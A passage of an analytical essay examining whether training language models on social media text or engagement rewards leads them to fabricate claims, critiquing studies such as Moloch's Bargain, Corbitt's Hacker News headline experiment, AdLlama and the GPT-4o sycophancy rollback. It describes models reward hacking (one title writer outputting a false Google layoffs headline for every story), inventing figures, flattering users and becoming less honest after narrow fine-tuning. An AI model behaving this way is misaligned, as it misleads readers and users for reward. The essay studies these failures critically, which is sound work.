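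A learning rate ten times lower (smaller changes to the weights at each step) prevented most of the harm, but the model also learned to predict the posts much less well. The damage therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the text. In commercial models, social media text is diluted by other text during pretraining. Xing and colleagues calculate that social and user-generated text makes up about 17% of the Pile, a public training collection from 2020. In their experiment, the continual pretraining used only tweets and came near the end of the models' training. The result is therefore more relevant to a developer who updates a finished model with recent tweets than to one who includes some tweets among trillions of other tokens.

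### What this implies for fabrication

Scores on science questions don't show how often a model makes things up. The study comes closest to measuring false statements when it sorts the wrong answers to these questions by type of failure. GPT-4o-mini labeled a failure a "factual error" when the model's reasoning made an incorrect claim about the subject. After training on short posts of any popularity, 33.3% of Llama's 402 failures were factual errors, or about 134. After training on short popular posts, 11.8% of its 501 failures were, or about 59. The model trained on popular posts usually gave no reasoning at all, so it had fewer chances to state a false fact, and the drop doesn't show that popularity made it more truthful.

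The study suggests two ways in which training on popular posts could lead to fabrication, though nobody has tested either with these models. The first is that the model gets worse at retrieving information from its context. To report honestly how long its program has been running, an agent must find the start time in its notes. A model that has become much worse at finding values in a long text will miss the start time more often, and may then write any duration that sounds plausible. Such fabricated claims would not be chosen to attract engagement, and they would be as likely to make a post duller as more exciting.

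The other is imitation of people who talk about themselves. Xing and colleagues counted first-person singular pronouns in samples of 5,000 posts and found them about four times as common in short popular posts as in long ignored ones. The popular posts were also angrier and more negative. Training on more first-person text gives a model more material for inventing experiences, even if every author was honest. It's unclear how much of the difference in pronoun use is related to popularity and how much to length, because the researchers compared only short popular posts with long ignored ones.

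The junk in the content pair includes misinformation and unsupported claims, but also spam and holiday boasts, and Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of misinformation or conspiracy theories. This pair also had weaker effects. Llama's reasoning accuracy fell from 76.6% to 67.7% when the text was entirely junk, but was 77.6% when 20% of the posts were high-quality.

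Other researchers have since reused the design to compare methods for picking out good samples from junk. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) mixed 5,000 good samples with 45,000 junk ones, following the Brain Rot dataset. It tested the resulting models on text prediction, word extraction and science knowledge, so it does not measure truthfulness either.

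Kilcher did test GPT-4chan for truthfulness. Fortune (2022) quotes him as saying in his video that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model", and adds that he admitted the benchmark's shortcomings might be the reason. His comparison also lacked a control, such as a copy of GPT-J fine-tuned on a similar amount of other text. The C4 result above shows how much training on ordinary text can change a model's scores. The 4chan posts were also not selected for popularity, so even a sound result would have been about forum text in general.

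A direct test would train one model on popular posts and another on ignored posts, with the two sets matched for length as well as subject. Both models would then write a post about the same record of a day's work, and any claim that isn't in the record would count as fabricated.

### Emergent misalignment as a possible bridge

Popular posts that contain falsehoods are mostly about particular things, such as a celebrity or a vaccine. To start fabricating in general, an agent trained on them would have to learn something broader than the individual claims. Fine-tuning experiments show that this kind of generalization can happen. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on code with security flaws can make it broadly misaligned when it answers open-ended questions about power, harm or society, an effect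 called emergent misalignment. Later studies produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

A very small change to a model can be enough. One of those studies used a single rank-1 adapter, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two vectors to one weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A change that small can hardly store new opinions on many subjects, so it more plausibly strengthens a general tendency the model already had. According to the persona selection account described earlier, training on bad advice would make the model more likely to write as the sort of character who gives bad advice, and that character also behaves badly in other situations.

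By this argument, a model trained on attention-seeking falsehoods from social media would take on the character of someone who makes things up for attention, and would keep doing so on new subjects and without an audience. The most relevant measurement comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), which fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, a test by Ren and colleagues that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Training on bad financial advice thus made the model somewhat more likely to say things it "believed" to be false.

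This result links narrow training to dishonesty, but honesty and misalignment did not change closely together. The researchers next added a vector associated with honesty to the model's internal activations while it wrote. With one method, honesty rose to 79.4%, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned. With the other, the figures were 74.6% and 20.8%. Both honesty scores were well above the model's starting level, so a model can evidently be honest by one measure and misaligned by the other. The reported comparison also did not include a model fine-tuned on sound financial advice, so some of the 10-point fall in honesty may be an effect of further training itself.

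Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment also varies between test questions. They could use a model's internal activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The starting model therefore matters, and training on the same falsehoods might make one model fabricate claims but barely change another.

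These results may not carry over to popular posts for a more basic reason. A model can recognise bad medical advice, which is presumably why training on it can push the model towards a bad character. An invented story about a boss looks just like a true one, so training on it should be no more likely to give the model the character of a liar than that of an honest employee. Emergent misalignment is therefore more plausible for popular claims that the model can recognise as false, such as well-known conspiracy theories. In addition, many popular posts are true or merely jokes, whereas the fine-tuning sets in these experiments were collections of bad examples.

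Xing and colleagues' safety results for Llama suggest a simpler mechanism. The model's AdvBench risk score rose from 61.4 at baseline to 83.8 after training on the posts labelled high-quality, and to 84.4 after training on the junk posts. Accurate, thoughtful tweets did almost as much harm as sensational ones, so the model can hardly have learned its bad behaviour from bad content. Xing and colleagues point to earlier research in which even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. If the training that teaches a chatbot not to claim a job or a child weakens in the same way, further training on any large set of personal posts could bring invented experiences back, even if those posts had received few likes.

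## Reward from a simulated audience

Xing and colleagues trained models on posts that people had written and other people had liked. An audience can also affect a model more directly, by choosing between the model's own drafts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models this way and asked whether they became less honest as a side effect. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, traces the paper's title to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, where Moloch, a god said to have demanded child sacrifice, stands for competitions that push everyone into behaviour nobody wants.

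This training used no posts written by people, so extra forum text can't explain any increase in a model's fabrication afterwards. However, the model's pretraining had presumably included plenty of forum text.

### How the experiment worked

For the social media task, El and Zou used 1,024 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model wrote two drafts of a post about each training article, following a prompt to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". Before each post, the model wrote out reasoning that the readers did not see.

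GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all 20 personas who served as readers. Each had a short biography from a dataset of character profiles. They included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered Shakespearean actor from the film comedy *Galaxy Quest*. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to imagine scrolling through a feed as the character and reading two posts. It had to "like" exactly one and write down the character's thoughts about both.

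The writer models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are freely downloadable and have about 8 billion parameters each. El and Zou trained rank-16 adapters, larger versions of the rank-1 adapter described earlier, for one pass over the training examples.

### The two loss functions

The first training method is rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which keeps the draft that most readers preferred and discards the other. Its loss is

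L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)]

Here a is the article, m₁ and m₂ are the two drafts with their reasoning, and y is the number of the winning draft (1 or 2). The model's weights are θ, π_θ(m_y | a) is the probability the model assigns to the winning draft given the article, and E is the average over the training articles. This is the same loss as in pretraining, applied to the model's own winning drafts. The losing draft does not appear in the loss, so nothing directly lowers that draft's probability. A draft that won by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that all 20 readers chose.

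The second method, text feedback (TFB), adds a term for the readers' written thoughts:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ E[log π_θ(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π_θ(t_k | a, m₁, m₂)]

Here tᵢ is what reader i wrote about the two drafts, k is the number of readers (20), and λ sets how much the new term counts (1 in the experiment). The model therefore also learns to predict 20 comments for each article. El and Zou hoped that the model would learn from the comments because a comment may mention which part of a draft appealed to the reader, while a vote shows only which draft won. The formula leaves out the reader's persona, so the model has to learn what such readers tend to say in general. The model receives no comments when it writes a new post, so they can affect its posts only through the weights, which it uses both to predict comments and to write.

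Neither loss has a term for accuracy. The article appears in both, but only as text that the model reads before it writes.

### More likes, and for one model more invented numbers

GPT-4o compared each test post with its article and judged whether the post introduced any number, statistic or other quantitative claim that the article did not explicitly contain. El and Zou call posts that did so disinformation, although that word usually implies an intent to mislead, which GPT-4o was not asked to assess. They also had GPT-4o-mini's personas choose between posts from each trained model and posts from its untrained version.

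| Writer | Training | Contests won against the untrained version | Posts flagged for new numbers | Flagged posts out of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66% | 17 |
| Qwen | RFT | 55.4% | 3.97% | 41 |
| Qwen | TFB | 57.5% | 4.79% | 49 |
| Llama | None | – | 7.78% | 80 |
| Llama | RFT | 52.8% | 6.64% | 68 |
| Llama | TFB | 52.4% | 5.53% | 57 |

The paper's best-known result, a 7.5% engagement boost with 188.6% more disinformation, comes from Qwen trained with TFB. Qwen won 57.5% of its contests, and the boost is the 7.5 percentage points above half, not a 7.5% increase in likes on a real site. The rise in disinformation was 32 more flagged posts per 1,024. Llama also won more contests after training, but the judge flagged fewer of its posts.

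A reader commenting on the Language Log post mocked the "spurious precision" of such figures, and a difference of one post does change the percentage substantially. If the judge had flagged 16 of untrained Qwen's posts instead of 17, the rise would have been 206%, and with 18 it would have been 172%. Still, chance variation in Qwen's posts can hardly explain the increase from 17 to 49, which is about four times its standard error (roughly √(17 + 49), or 8 posts). Llama's results are less certain. Its count fell by 23 posts with TFB, which is about two standard errors, and by 12 with RFT, which is only one.

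The judge also looked for posts that encouraged unsafe or illegal behaviour. For Qwen with TFB, these rose from 1.60% to 1.86% of posts, a difference of about three posts, which the abstract reports as a 16.3% increase.

El and Zou give an average rise of 71.1% for disinformation on social media. They calculated it by averaging the relative changes for both models and both methods:

(139.2 + 188.6 − 14.7 − 28.9) ÷ 4 ≈ 71

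Averaging the two models' rates before calculating the relative change gives a much smaller increase. The average share of flagged posts was 4.72% before training, 5.31% after RFT and 5.16% after TFB, relative increases of 12% and 9%. The published average is much higher because Qwen started from a low rate. With TFB, Qwen's rise of 3.13 percentage points is a 189% increase, while Llama's fall of 2.25 points is only a 29% decrease. Neither average describes either model well, because the two moved in opposite directions and ended up with similar rates.

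In the other two tasks, models wrote sales pitches for electronics and campaign statements for politicians. One pitch by a model trained with TFB described a watch case as made of a "soft and flexible silicone material", which the product description did not mention. After training, the judge flagged more misrepresentation in sales and more invented numbers in elections for both models, though the rate for Llama's sales pitches with TFB rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a difference of about three pitches. The abstract also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with TFB with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation with RFT. That version of Qwen gained only 2.4 points in votes. El and Zou give the same headline figures in the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

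Across all three tasks, they find that misalignment rose in nine of ten combinations of model and measure. The exception is Llama's invented numbers on social media. They also report a strong positive correlation between audience gains and misalignment in eight of the ten. But each correlation uses only three versions of a model, one untrained and two trained, and three points often line up by chance.

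### Why readers might reward an invented number

The personas' prompt contained a biography and the two posts but not the news article, so they had nothing to check a figure against. GPT-4o-mini may have learned about a famous event in training, but the prompt didn't ask it to verify anything. The model was therefore rewarded for how appealing a figure was, not for its accuracy, and readers who liked specific posts would reward an invented figure as readily as a real one.

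How far could the votes raise the rate of fabrication? Let f be the share of drafts with an invented number, and let w be the probability that such a draft beats a draft without one. A winning draft contains an invented number if both drafts do, or if only one does and it wins, so the share among winning drafts is

f² + 2f(1 − f)w

If readers don't care about the invented number, w is 0.5 and the share stays at f. But a majority vote amplifies small preferences. If the number makes each of 20 readers 60% likely to choose the post, and they decide independently, the post wins about 81% of the time, with ties split evenly. At untrained Qwen's rate of 1.66%, invented numbers would then appear in 2.7% of winning drafts, or 3.3% if a draft with an invented number always beat one without.

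Qwen's actual rate after RFT was 4.0%. Since RFT trains the model to reproduce its winning drafts, a preference for invented numbers doesn't easily explain the whole increase, even under the most favourable assumption. The counts are small, so chance could account for the excess over 3.3%, and the calculation assumes that Qwen invented numbers as often on the training articles as on the test articles. But the readers could not tell which numbers were invented, so they are unlikely to have preferred them strongly enough to make nearly every such draft win.

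It seems more likely that Qwen learned to write in a way that the readers liked and that produced invented numbers as a by-product. For example, it may have learned to include more numbers. Each added number is another chance for an error, so the share of flagged posts would rise even if Qwen copied each number as reliably as before. El and Zou measured the share of posts with an unsupported number, but testing this explanation would require the share of numbers that were unsupported.

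The same explanation could account for Llama's result. Its untrained version was flagged nearly five times as often as Qwen's. If Llama's posts were already full of figures and the readers preferred warmer posts with fewer figures, training for likes would have made Llama fabricate less. This is only a guess, but it shows that an audience that can't check facts needn't push every model towards fabrication, because the effect depends on what the readers like and how the model wrote before training.

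The experiment compared trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change may also have come from fine-tuning itself, as with Xing and colleagues' web pages. A control could be a copy of Qwen fine-tuned on drafts picked by coin toss. If that copy also wrote more unsupported figures, the readers' choices would not have caused all of the increase. For TFB, the control could learn to predict the same comments but train on randomly picked drafts.

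### From 78 dead to 80

El and Zou's example of disinformation on social media concerns a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that targeted the Hazara, a Shiite community. The source article reported at least 78 dead and 180 injured. The untrained model's post mentioned a deadly explosion but gave no figures. After RFT, the model's post repeated the article's figures. After training with TFB, its post said "another brutal bombing" had killed 80 and injured 180.

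The judge's question covers this case because the number 80 isn't in the article, but it is much less clear that the post is a lie meant to attract engagement. Two extra deaths hardly make a bombing more shocking, and a writer exaggerating for likes could have picked a far larger number or raised the number of injured too. The model may have rounded 78 to 80, as people often do, which would make the post imprecise rather than fabricated. It may also have seen other reports of the bombing in pretraining with a higher toll, since "at least 78" is only a minimum.

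The example also fits the by-product explanation. The untrained model gave no figures, while both trained versions did, one correctly and one incorrectly. If Qwen or Llama learned from the votes that casualty figures attract likes, the wrong toll might be a copying error that the untrained model could not have made.

Several checks could distinguish a lie from an error. Researchers could have the trained model write the post many times. Copying errors should fall on both sides of 78, while exaggeration should mostly raise the toll. Researchers could also show the personas two posts that differ only in whether they give 78 or 80. If the votes split evenly, the personas don't prefer the higher figure, so such a preference can't have taught the model to write it. A third check is to give the trained model the article and ask it directly how many people died, as in the test for lying described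 earlier.

The model's reasoning before the post might show, for instance, that it planned to make the toll sound worse, but El and Zou do not quote that reasoning when they discuss Quetta. They say such subtle changes are especially concerning in crisis reporting, where wrong numbers can feed panic and mistrust, a concern that applies equally to errors and lies.

The watch case is a clearer example of fabrication. Nothing in the product description could be loosely restated as "silicone", and a customer choosing between two cases might well prefer one whose material is named. But the model may just have filled in what watch cases are usually made of.

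### The instruction to stay faithful

According to El and Zou, the harmful behaviour emerges even when models are "explicitly instructed to remain truthful and grounded". This is literally true of Qwen, since every prompt for a social media post, in training and in testing, asked it to stay faithful to the facts, and the share of flagged posts still rose. But it is a weak test of instructions in general, because the request for accuracy was only half a sentence and the other half asked for the most likes. El and Zou did not try a stricter instruction, such as telling the model to use only figures from the article. They also did not run the experiment without the request for accuracy, so their results don't show how much fabrication it prevented. More than 95% of Qwen's posts passed the judge's check even after TFB, and Llama followed the instruction better after training than before.

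The training may have weakened the instruction's effect. RFT trains the model to produce each winning draft in response to a prompt that asks for faithfulness, so when a winning draft contains an invented figure, the model becomes more likely to invent figures when given that prompt. A stronger instruction might reduce the number of drafts with invented figures, but training would still reinforce any that won.

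El and Zou tested their models on new articles but on the same task, with prompts that also asked for likes, so the experiment cannot show whether the trained models would fabricate in other situations. The paper's subtitle nevertheless uses the phrase "emergent misalignment", which in the fine-tuning studies described earlier meant bad behaviour spreading far beyond the subject of the training. An agent that had learned to invent figures for likes might or might not stop when someone asked it for a plain summary of the same article. Asking the trained Qwen for such a summary would be an easy way to find out.

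### Another audience and the limits of the judge

El and Zou repeated all the experiments with a second audience, replacing the biographies with randomly drawn demographic profiles that gave only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. On the social media task, all four trained models again beat their untrained versions, winning 52.4% to 55.8% of contests. Flagged posts rose by 77.4% for Qwen with TFB but fell by 11.9% for Qwen with RFT. For Llama, they fell by 25.1% with RFT and 3.4% with TFB.

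Across the two audiences, all eight training runs on the social media task made the posts more popular, but only three, all with Qwen, raised the share with invented numbers. This is the paper's most relevant result for whether engagement rewards teach fabrication, and it is much less alarming than the abstract. Within each model, the runs that won more contests tended to show larger increases or smaller falls in flagged posts, which gives some support for a trade-off. But there were only four runs per model, and win rates with different audiences aren't strictly comparable.

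El and Zou acknowledge that their results for disinformation depend more on the audience than their results for populist language and misleading sales pitches. They suggest that the rhetoric behind disinformation may appeal to a reader's worldview or life experience, which a biography includes and a demographic profile does not. The differences may also be partly noise, because they trained only one model for each combination of writer, task, method and audience. The paper's standard deviations come from running the GPT-4o judge three times on the results, so they measure how consistent its judgments are, not how much results would vary between training runs.

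The untrained models provide a rough measure of the noise, because they had no training on the audience's votes and should score about the same in both sets of experiments. The judge flagged 0.91% of untrained Qwen's sales pitches for misrepresentation in one set and 1.17% in the other, a relative difference of 29%. For invented numbers in Qwen's campaign statements, the untrained rates were 5.7% and about 6.6%. A relative change of 10 or 20% in this study is therefore weak evidence on its own. The near tripling for Qwen on social media is much larger.

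El and Zou checked the judge against human labels for 20 posts or pitches per measure. On invented numbers in social media posts, the judge and the human labels agreed in 18 cases, with one false alarm and one miss. Twenty posts are too few to establish the error rate of a judge that flags only 2 to 8% of posts, because even a low rate of misses among the many unflagged posts could greatly change the totals.

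The judge's question also covers only numbers. One of the articles reports that Roger Federer objected to moving the French Open from Roland Garros, its home since 1928. The judge could flag a post saying that the tournament had been there for over 80 years, even though that follows from the date. A post saying that Federer was in tears as he spoke would pass, because it contains no number. The study therefore doesn't measure invented quotations, scenes or motives, which may well attract more likes than an altered figure. It also doesn't test for invented personal experiences, since every post was about somebody else's news.

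### Human readers and other models

The only test with human readers covered the sales task. El and Zou recruited 40 people online and used answers from the 38 who passed attention checks. Each person saw about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one written by untrained Llama and the other by Llama trained with TFB, and picked the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers.

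El and Zou report that a result this far from 50% would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00016), but their calculation treats the 925 choices as independent. There were only 49 pairs of descriptions, and 19 people judged each pair. If people mostly agreed about which description in a pair was better, the choices contain much less information than 925 independent ones would. If they agreed completely, the result would be like winning 56% of 49 contests, which happens easily by chance. The true uncertainty lies somewhere between that case and full independence.

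This test shows at most that preferences learned from GPT-4o-mini can carry over to human shoppers. It did not measure whether people noticed false claims or liked them, and participants had no original product description to compare with the two versions. The study did not show the social media posts to people, so the 7.5-point gain was only among 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini.

El and Zou suggest that a simulated audience may prefer posts that resemble its own writing. TFB could encourage this resemblance, because it trains the model to predict text that GPT-4o-mini wrote. El and Zou also tried GPT-4o-mini as the writer, which would have less to gain from learning its readers' style because it already sounds like them. On the social media task with biographical readers, it won 51.7% of contests after RFT and 49.0% after TFB, compared with 55.4% and 57.5% for Qwen, which hints at such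 an effect. But it won 53.2% and 52.1% with demographic profiles and improved considerably on the sales task, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

The paper reports only win rates for GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't show whether that model also invented more numbers. OpenAI's system accepted the jobs to train it on the social media and sales tasks but rejected the elections job as unsafe.

Qwen and Llama, both 8-billion-parameter models, behaved differently, so it is hard to predict which one a much more capable writer would resemble. A more capable model should copy a death toll from an article more reliably, which would remove the accidental errors. It might also be better at learning what its simulated readers like and that they never check its claims. Real readers sometimes check or already know the story, and El and Zou expect that training on their reactions could therefore discourage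 fabrication.

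## Reward from real votes, clicks and ratings

Real readers can discourage a false claim only if they see it. A model in training may write many thousands of drafts, too many for a developer to post on a real site and wait for votes on each. Developers can instead use votes people have already cast on other texts to train a reward model that predicts how people would vote on new ones, but then readers who would have spotted a false claim never see it.

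### From old votes to a reward

Kyle Corbitt, founder of the fine-tuning company OpenPipe, tried this on Hacker News, a forum where users submit and vote on stories, mostly about technology. His *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time* described the first stage in October 2024. He collected 114,000 stories with their upvote counts and trained a reward model to predict the count from details such as a story's title, text and date.

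A reward model can be almost the same program as a language model. Writing on Hacker News as kcorbitt (2024), he explained that a model that writes text ends in a separate output for every token it could write next, while a reward model ends in a single output, which is the predicted reward. The training at this stage was ordinary regression, which lowers the average of

(r(x, y) − s)²

over past stories. Here x is the story's text, y is its title, r(x, y) is the predicted score and s is the actual score, both on a logarithmic scale. The training run took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor and cost $4.05. The typical error was 1.11, which means that predictions were off by a factor of about 3 (e^1.11), so a story predicted to get 30 votes might well get 10 or 90. The model also guessed too high for unpopular stories and too low for popular ones.

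In the second stage, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train a writer model, which receives a story without its title and suggests one. The reward is the reward model's score for the suggested title. Nobody votes on the new titles, and the data don't label whether a title was true, so truth can affect the reward only to the extent that it affected the old votes in a way the reward model could learn.

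### One headline for every story

In a 2025 talk, *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt said that the writer's titles looked good to him for about the first thousand training steps. Around step 1,200, the predicted score jumped. The writer had begun to ignore the articles and give every one of them the title "Google lays off 80% of workforce".

Corbitt told the story somewhat differently on a podcast, Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*. There, the headline was "Google lays off 75% of workforce effectively immediately", the jump came after about 100 steps, and the average predicted score rose from about 3 votes to about 180. The talk is probably more reliable on the number of steps, because he was showing a chart of the run, and on the podcast he said he didn't remember the number exactly. The order of events, the kind of headline and the fix are the same in both accounts.

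This is a much clearer case of fabrication than El and Zou's death toll of 80. An article about a database or a programming language gives no basis for a headline about layoffs at Google, and a copying error can't explain why the same headline appeared every time. It also shows that a model can fabricate claims for predicted engagement alone, since no Hacker News readers voted for these titles.

The reason lies in what the reward model had seen. People who submit a story usually give it a title that describes it, so the data would contain hardly any layoff headlines above articles about something else. Suppose we split the predicted score into three parts:

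r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

where a is the appeal of the story, b is the appeal of the title, and c depends on how well they fit together. The writer cannot change the story, so a makes no difference to its choice. If the reward model has learned almost nothing about fit, c is close to zero and the best title is simply the one with the highest b. That title is the same for every story, which is what Corbitt found.

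The votes could have been sensible when people cast them. If Google really had laid off most of its employees, the news would deserve many votes. If the data contains 99 true headlines of this kind with 200 votes each and one false one with 2, a reward model that can't tell them apart will predict about 198 votes for any such headline. A writer that produces only false ones will still receive that reward every time.

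Corbitt joked that the headline probably would get upvoted. It might do well once, at least until readers opened the article, but it would be unlikely to do well a hundred times in a row because old news gets few votes. The reward model scored each title separately, so it did not account for repetition.

The reward model was trained on forum posts, but the writer received only a number for each title, so it is unclear what the writer learned from social media text. Reinforcement learning can make a headline more common only if the writer already sometimes produces it or something close to it. The writer presumably learned to write layoff headlines in pretraining, where most of them may have been accurate news. The votes then determined which kind of headline it wrote every time.

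### Why more training made it worse

Corbitt's writer first learned some useful things, such as that Hacker News titles do better with only the first letter capitalised. Its later collapse fits a pattern known as over-optimisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as continued training on a stand-in for the real goal, which first improves performance on that goal and then makes it worse. The RLHF Book lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* connects this to Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

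Choosing the draft with the highest predicted score favours drafts that the reward model overrates. Suppose each predicted score is the draft's real appeal plus the model's error, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we keep the draft with the highest prediction out of 10, its predicted score is on average about 2.2 above the mean, and half of that is error. If we keep the best of 100, the prediction is about 3.5 above the mean, and again half is error. The average error in the chosen draft grows from about 1.1 to 1.8 because we choose from more drafts, even though the reward model is equally accurate in both cases.

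In this example, real appeal also keeps growing because the errors are equally large everywhere. A trained reward model is likely to make larger errors on text unlike its training data, because no past votes on such text were available to correct them. As the writer moves away from ordinary titles, error may make up a growing share of any gain in predicted score, and real appeal can start to fall.

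To fix this, Corbitt added a second language model that checked whether the article supported everything in the title. He said on the podcast that an unsupported title received a score of zero. This gave the title-writing model an incentive to match titles to the story, which the old votes had not provided, and Corbitt said that it "worked great".

Corbitt gave no figures for how many unsupported titles remained. He argued on Cognitive Revolution that such tricks are easy to find, because a model that discovers one will use it as often as possible, so it will show up in any random sample of outputs. This is convincing for a headline that appears on every article, but less so for exaggerations that differ from one article to the next, such as "twice as fast" in one title and "the first" in another. The titles from the first thousand steps may have contained some of these, since he judged them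 by whether they looked like good Hacker News titles and didn't say he had checked them against the articles at that stage.

### Clicks on Facebook ads

Meta has used a similar method in a product. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. An advertiser types in an ad, receives several variations, and decides which to run.

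The researchers' data came from an older tool that let advertisers test several human-written texts for the same ad. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so they could attribute differences in clicks to the text. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, and built about 7 million pairs in which one text had a higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) than the other.

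Instead of predicting the click rate itself, their reward model predicts which text in a pair will do better. The predicted probability that text y₁ beats text y₂, given the prompt x, is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

so that equal rewards mean an even chance. The researchers had also tried predicting click rates directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

Even the better reward model picked the right text in only about 57% of new pairs, where guessing would get 50%. This is partly because clicks are noisy. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and Facebook shows each 2,000 times, the better text gets more clicks only about 71% of the time. A reward model trained on such a weak signal would have trouble learning that readers are slightly less likely to click on claims they doubt.

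Jiang and colleagues then trained the writer, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π, π_ref) − α length(y)

The middle term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference version of itself. The symbols π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference versions give to possible texts, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart these two distributions are. The last term discourages long ads. The numbers α and β set the size of the penalties.

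The KL penalty discourages tricks like Corbitt's headline, but it penalizes unusual text whether or not it is false, so it discourages common, plausible falsehoods much less. Suppose an untrained title writer would produce the layoff headline once in a trillion attempts. A writer that always produces it has a KL of ln(10¹²), or about 27.6. If the reward is logarithmic, raising the predicted votes from 3 to 180 adds ln(60), or about 4.1, to the reward. This gain outweighs the penalty when β is below about 0.15. Now suppose the untrained model falsely adds "free delivery" to one ad in 50. A model that always makes this claim and is otherwise unchanged has a KL of only ln(50), or about 3.9, so the claim needs about a seventh as much extra reward to outweigh the penalty.

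The researchers found that, even with these penalties, training for too long made the text irrelevant or repetitive while the reward kept rising. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments to help choose a version from before this happened.

The test of AdLlama included 34,849 advertisers in the United States and ran from February to April 2024. About half received AdLlama, and the others received a model trained only to imitate good examples of ad text. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more ad variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8.

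Jiang and colleagues report no test of whether AdLlama's ads were truthful. Their list of future work includes creativity, tone and the variety of ads, but not accuracy. They knew that rewriting can introduce false claims, because they mention that the earlier imitation model's training examples had a higher rate of hallucination when a larger language model wrote them. The study shows that training on past clicks can raise real clicks, but not whether some of the extra clicks came from invented claims.

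There is reason to expect a milder form of the problem Corbitt had. Ads that offer free delivery presumably get more clicks, and most sellers who wrote such ads presumably did offer it. The reward model would then give a high score to the same words in an ad for a shop that charges for delivery. People also click before they can find out whether the offer is real. The researchers used clicks as a stand-in for purchases because purchases are rarer and therefore noisier. Rewarding purchases instead might discourage some false claims, since customers see the shop's own page before they buy.

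However, every AdLlama text needed approval from an advertiser, who knows whether delivery is free and can edit or reject the text. Corbitt's writer had no such check until he added the judge. The advertisers' check depends on how carefully they read the suggestions, and they may not mind a flattering exaggeration.

AdLlama also learned from a fixed collection of old ads. The researchers suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into training, which would let readers correct some of the reward model's mistakes. An absurd headline's predicted score would fall if people ignored it, but this wouldn't correct the score of a false claim that people kept clicking on. Corbitt said on Cognitive Revolution that a couple of his company's customers already train their models continuously and put the new weights into use, though he didn't say what they reward.

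### Thumbs up for ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. For example, suppose a flattering reply scores −1 on the main reward and +3 on users' ratings, and the total is a weighted average of the two. Raising the weight of the ratings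 from 10% to 30% changes the total from −0.6 to +0.2, so training encourages the reply instead of discouraging it.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because users had responded well. A trial that measures users' approval is unlikely to reveal sycophancy as a fault if users like it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

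In this episode, rewarding people's immediate reactions probably helped make a widely used product's model worse in a way its developer did not intend, which supports one part of the engagement explanation. The evidence is limited because the update combined several changes, including some to memory, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

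Flattery also differs from fabricating claims for an audience. A model that calls a bad business plan brilliant gives an insincere, or at least unhelpful, opinion, but it hasn't necessarily invented any facts. It is also writing to one person, whose views it can see in the conversation, while an agent that posts publicly has to appeal to strangers. OpenAI's account contains no figures on false statements, so it doesn't show whether the update made the model fabricate more.

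### Ratings from people who cannot check

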